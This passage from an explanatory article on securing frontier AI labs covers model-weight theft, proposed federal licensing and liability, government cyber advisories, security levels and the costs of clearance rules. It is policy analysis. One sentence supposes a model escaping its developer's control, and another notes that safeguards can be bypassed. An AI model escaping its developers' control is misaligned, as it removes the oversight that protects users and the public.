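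Amodei's essay outlines a broader federal law. Companies would have to assess their risks, including security risks, each time they began to train or internally use a new frontier model, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested a federal AI standards centre might decide when a pause was warranted. The law would make security a condition of training, which no current American law does.

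In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety because the incentives don't line up. Weight theft is a good example. If a state used a stolen model to hack a hospital, the hospital could hold the lab liable only by identifying the model, which few victims could do, and then proving that it was stolen and that the lab had been careless.

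### What governments offer

Governments mostly provide warnings and advice. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attacks were faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not of a new kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

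Both notices are useful to ordinary companies, but neither is specific to AI labs. The British reassurance applies to the overall rise in attacks, and much less to a group that spends months on one target, as the Binance thieves did, because such a group can look for weaknesses that good practice has missed.

The joint advisories on distillation and AI agents are closer to what AI labs need, as is the White House's promise to share information about distillation. Anthropic already gives the authorities and other companies intelligence about hackers it has caught, when it considers this appropriate.

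Government testing gives limited protection against the theft of model weights. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart mainly test what models can do and how easily users can bypass their safeguards, so a model could pass even if its weights are stored on a poorly secured server.

Amodei also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline could be valuable if a model escaped its developer's control, but a lab that suspected Chinese spies of stealing its weights would learn little by using it.

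Labs lack specific, secret warnings more than anything else. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an intercepted call that a foreign service has recruited somebody at a particular data centre. The agency can't publish this without revealing the interception, but it can tell a lab employee who holds a security clearance, if the lab has one. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share such warnings, and their experts ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance.

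### Can companies protect themselves from states?

Some people who work on AI risk think companies can't secure their model weights alone. *Lock Down the Labs* makes the starkest case, arguing that even North Korea might be able to steal weights at the labs' current level of security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. No company would willingly pay for all of that work, so the proposed remedy is a partnership between companies and government.

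One argument for leaving companies in charge is that they would have to do much of the necessary work anyway. Only a lab can cut the number of copies of its weights or change how its staff use them. Leading labs can also pay for a lot of security. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the training delay.

Governments also lose secrets. North Korean hackers spread the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 using an attack tool that the NSA had reportedly developed and failed to protect. A government that guards a lab's weights may also want a say in how the lab uses them, or a copy for itself.

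Most of this disagreement is about the highest levels of security. SL3 would have been enough to stop most known attacks on AI companies, and labs can reach it without a government. Against a top-priority operation, secret intelligence, thorough background checks and the threat of retaliation would also help, but companies can't buy them. Governments could provide the intelligence without taking control of anything, so it makes sense to start there. It is harder to decide whether they should impose rules on labs in return for the other two.

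### What protection would cost

Such rules would make labs less open. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its complete risk reports to all regular staff, because some of the contents are too sensitive, and now guarantees them to at least 200 people. Other regular staff get a version with small omissions, and the public sees even less. This is reasonable security, but fewer people can now notice when a report is wrong. Government secrecy would probably restrict access further, and it could stop researchers from publishing safety work that other labs need.

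Foreign researchers could lose the most from clearance requirements. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. A lab that required everyone to hold a clearance would lose many of its best people, some of them to Chinese competitors.

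The worry behind such a rule has some basis, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home. But nationality is a poor test of loyalty, and several of the people who helped North Koreans get jobs under false names were American. A better rule would limit strict vetting to the few people who can copy the weights and use technical controls for everyone else. It would work only if a lab had already made that group small, which is another reason to do so early.

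Strict rules would also favour the companies that can afford them. Isolated networks and guards cost roughly the same whether a lab has 300 employees or 5,000, so a universal SL4 requirement might leave only a handful of developers in business. Anthropic's proposed law would partly avoid this because one of its thresholds is annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development. But a state might still find a good model with weak protection at a developer that spends $900 million.
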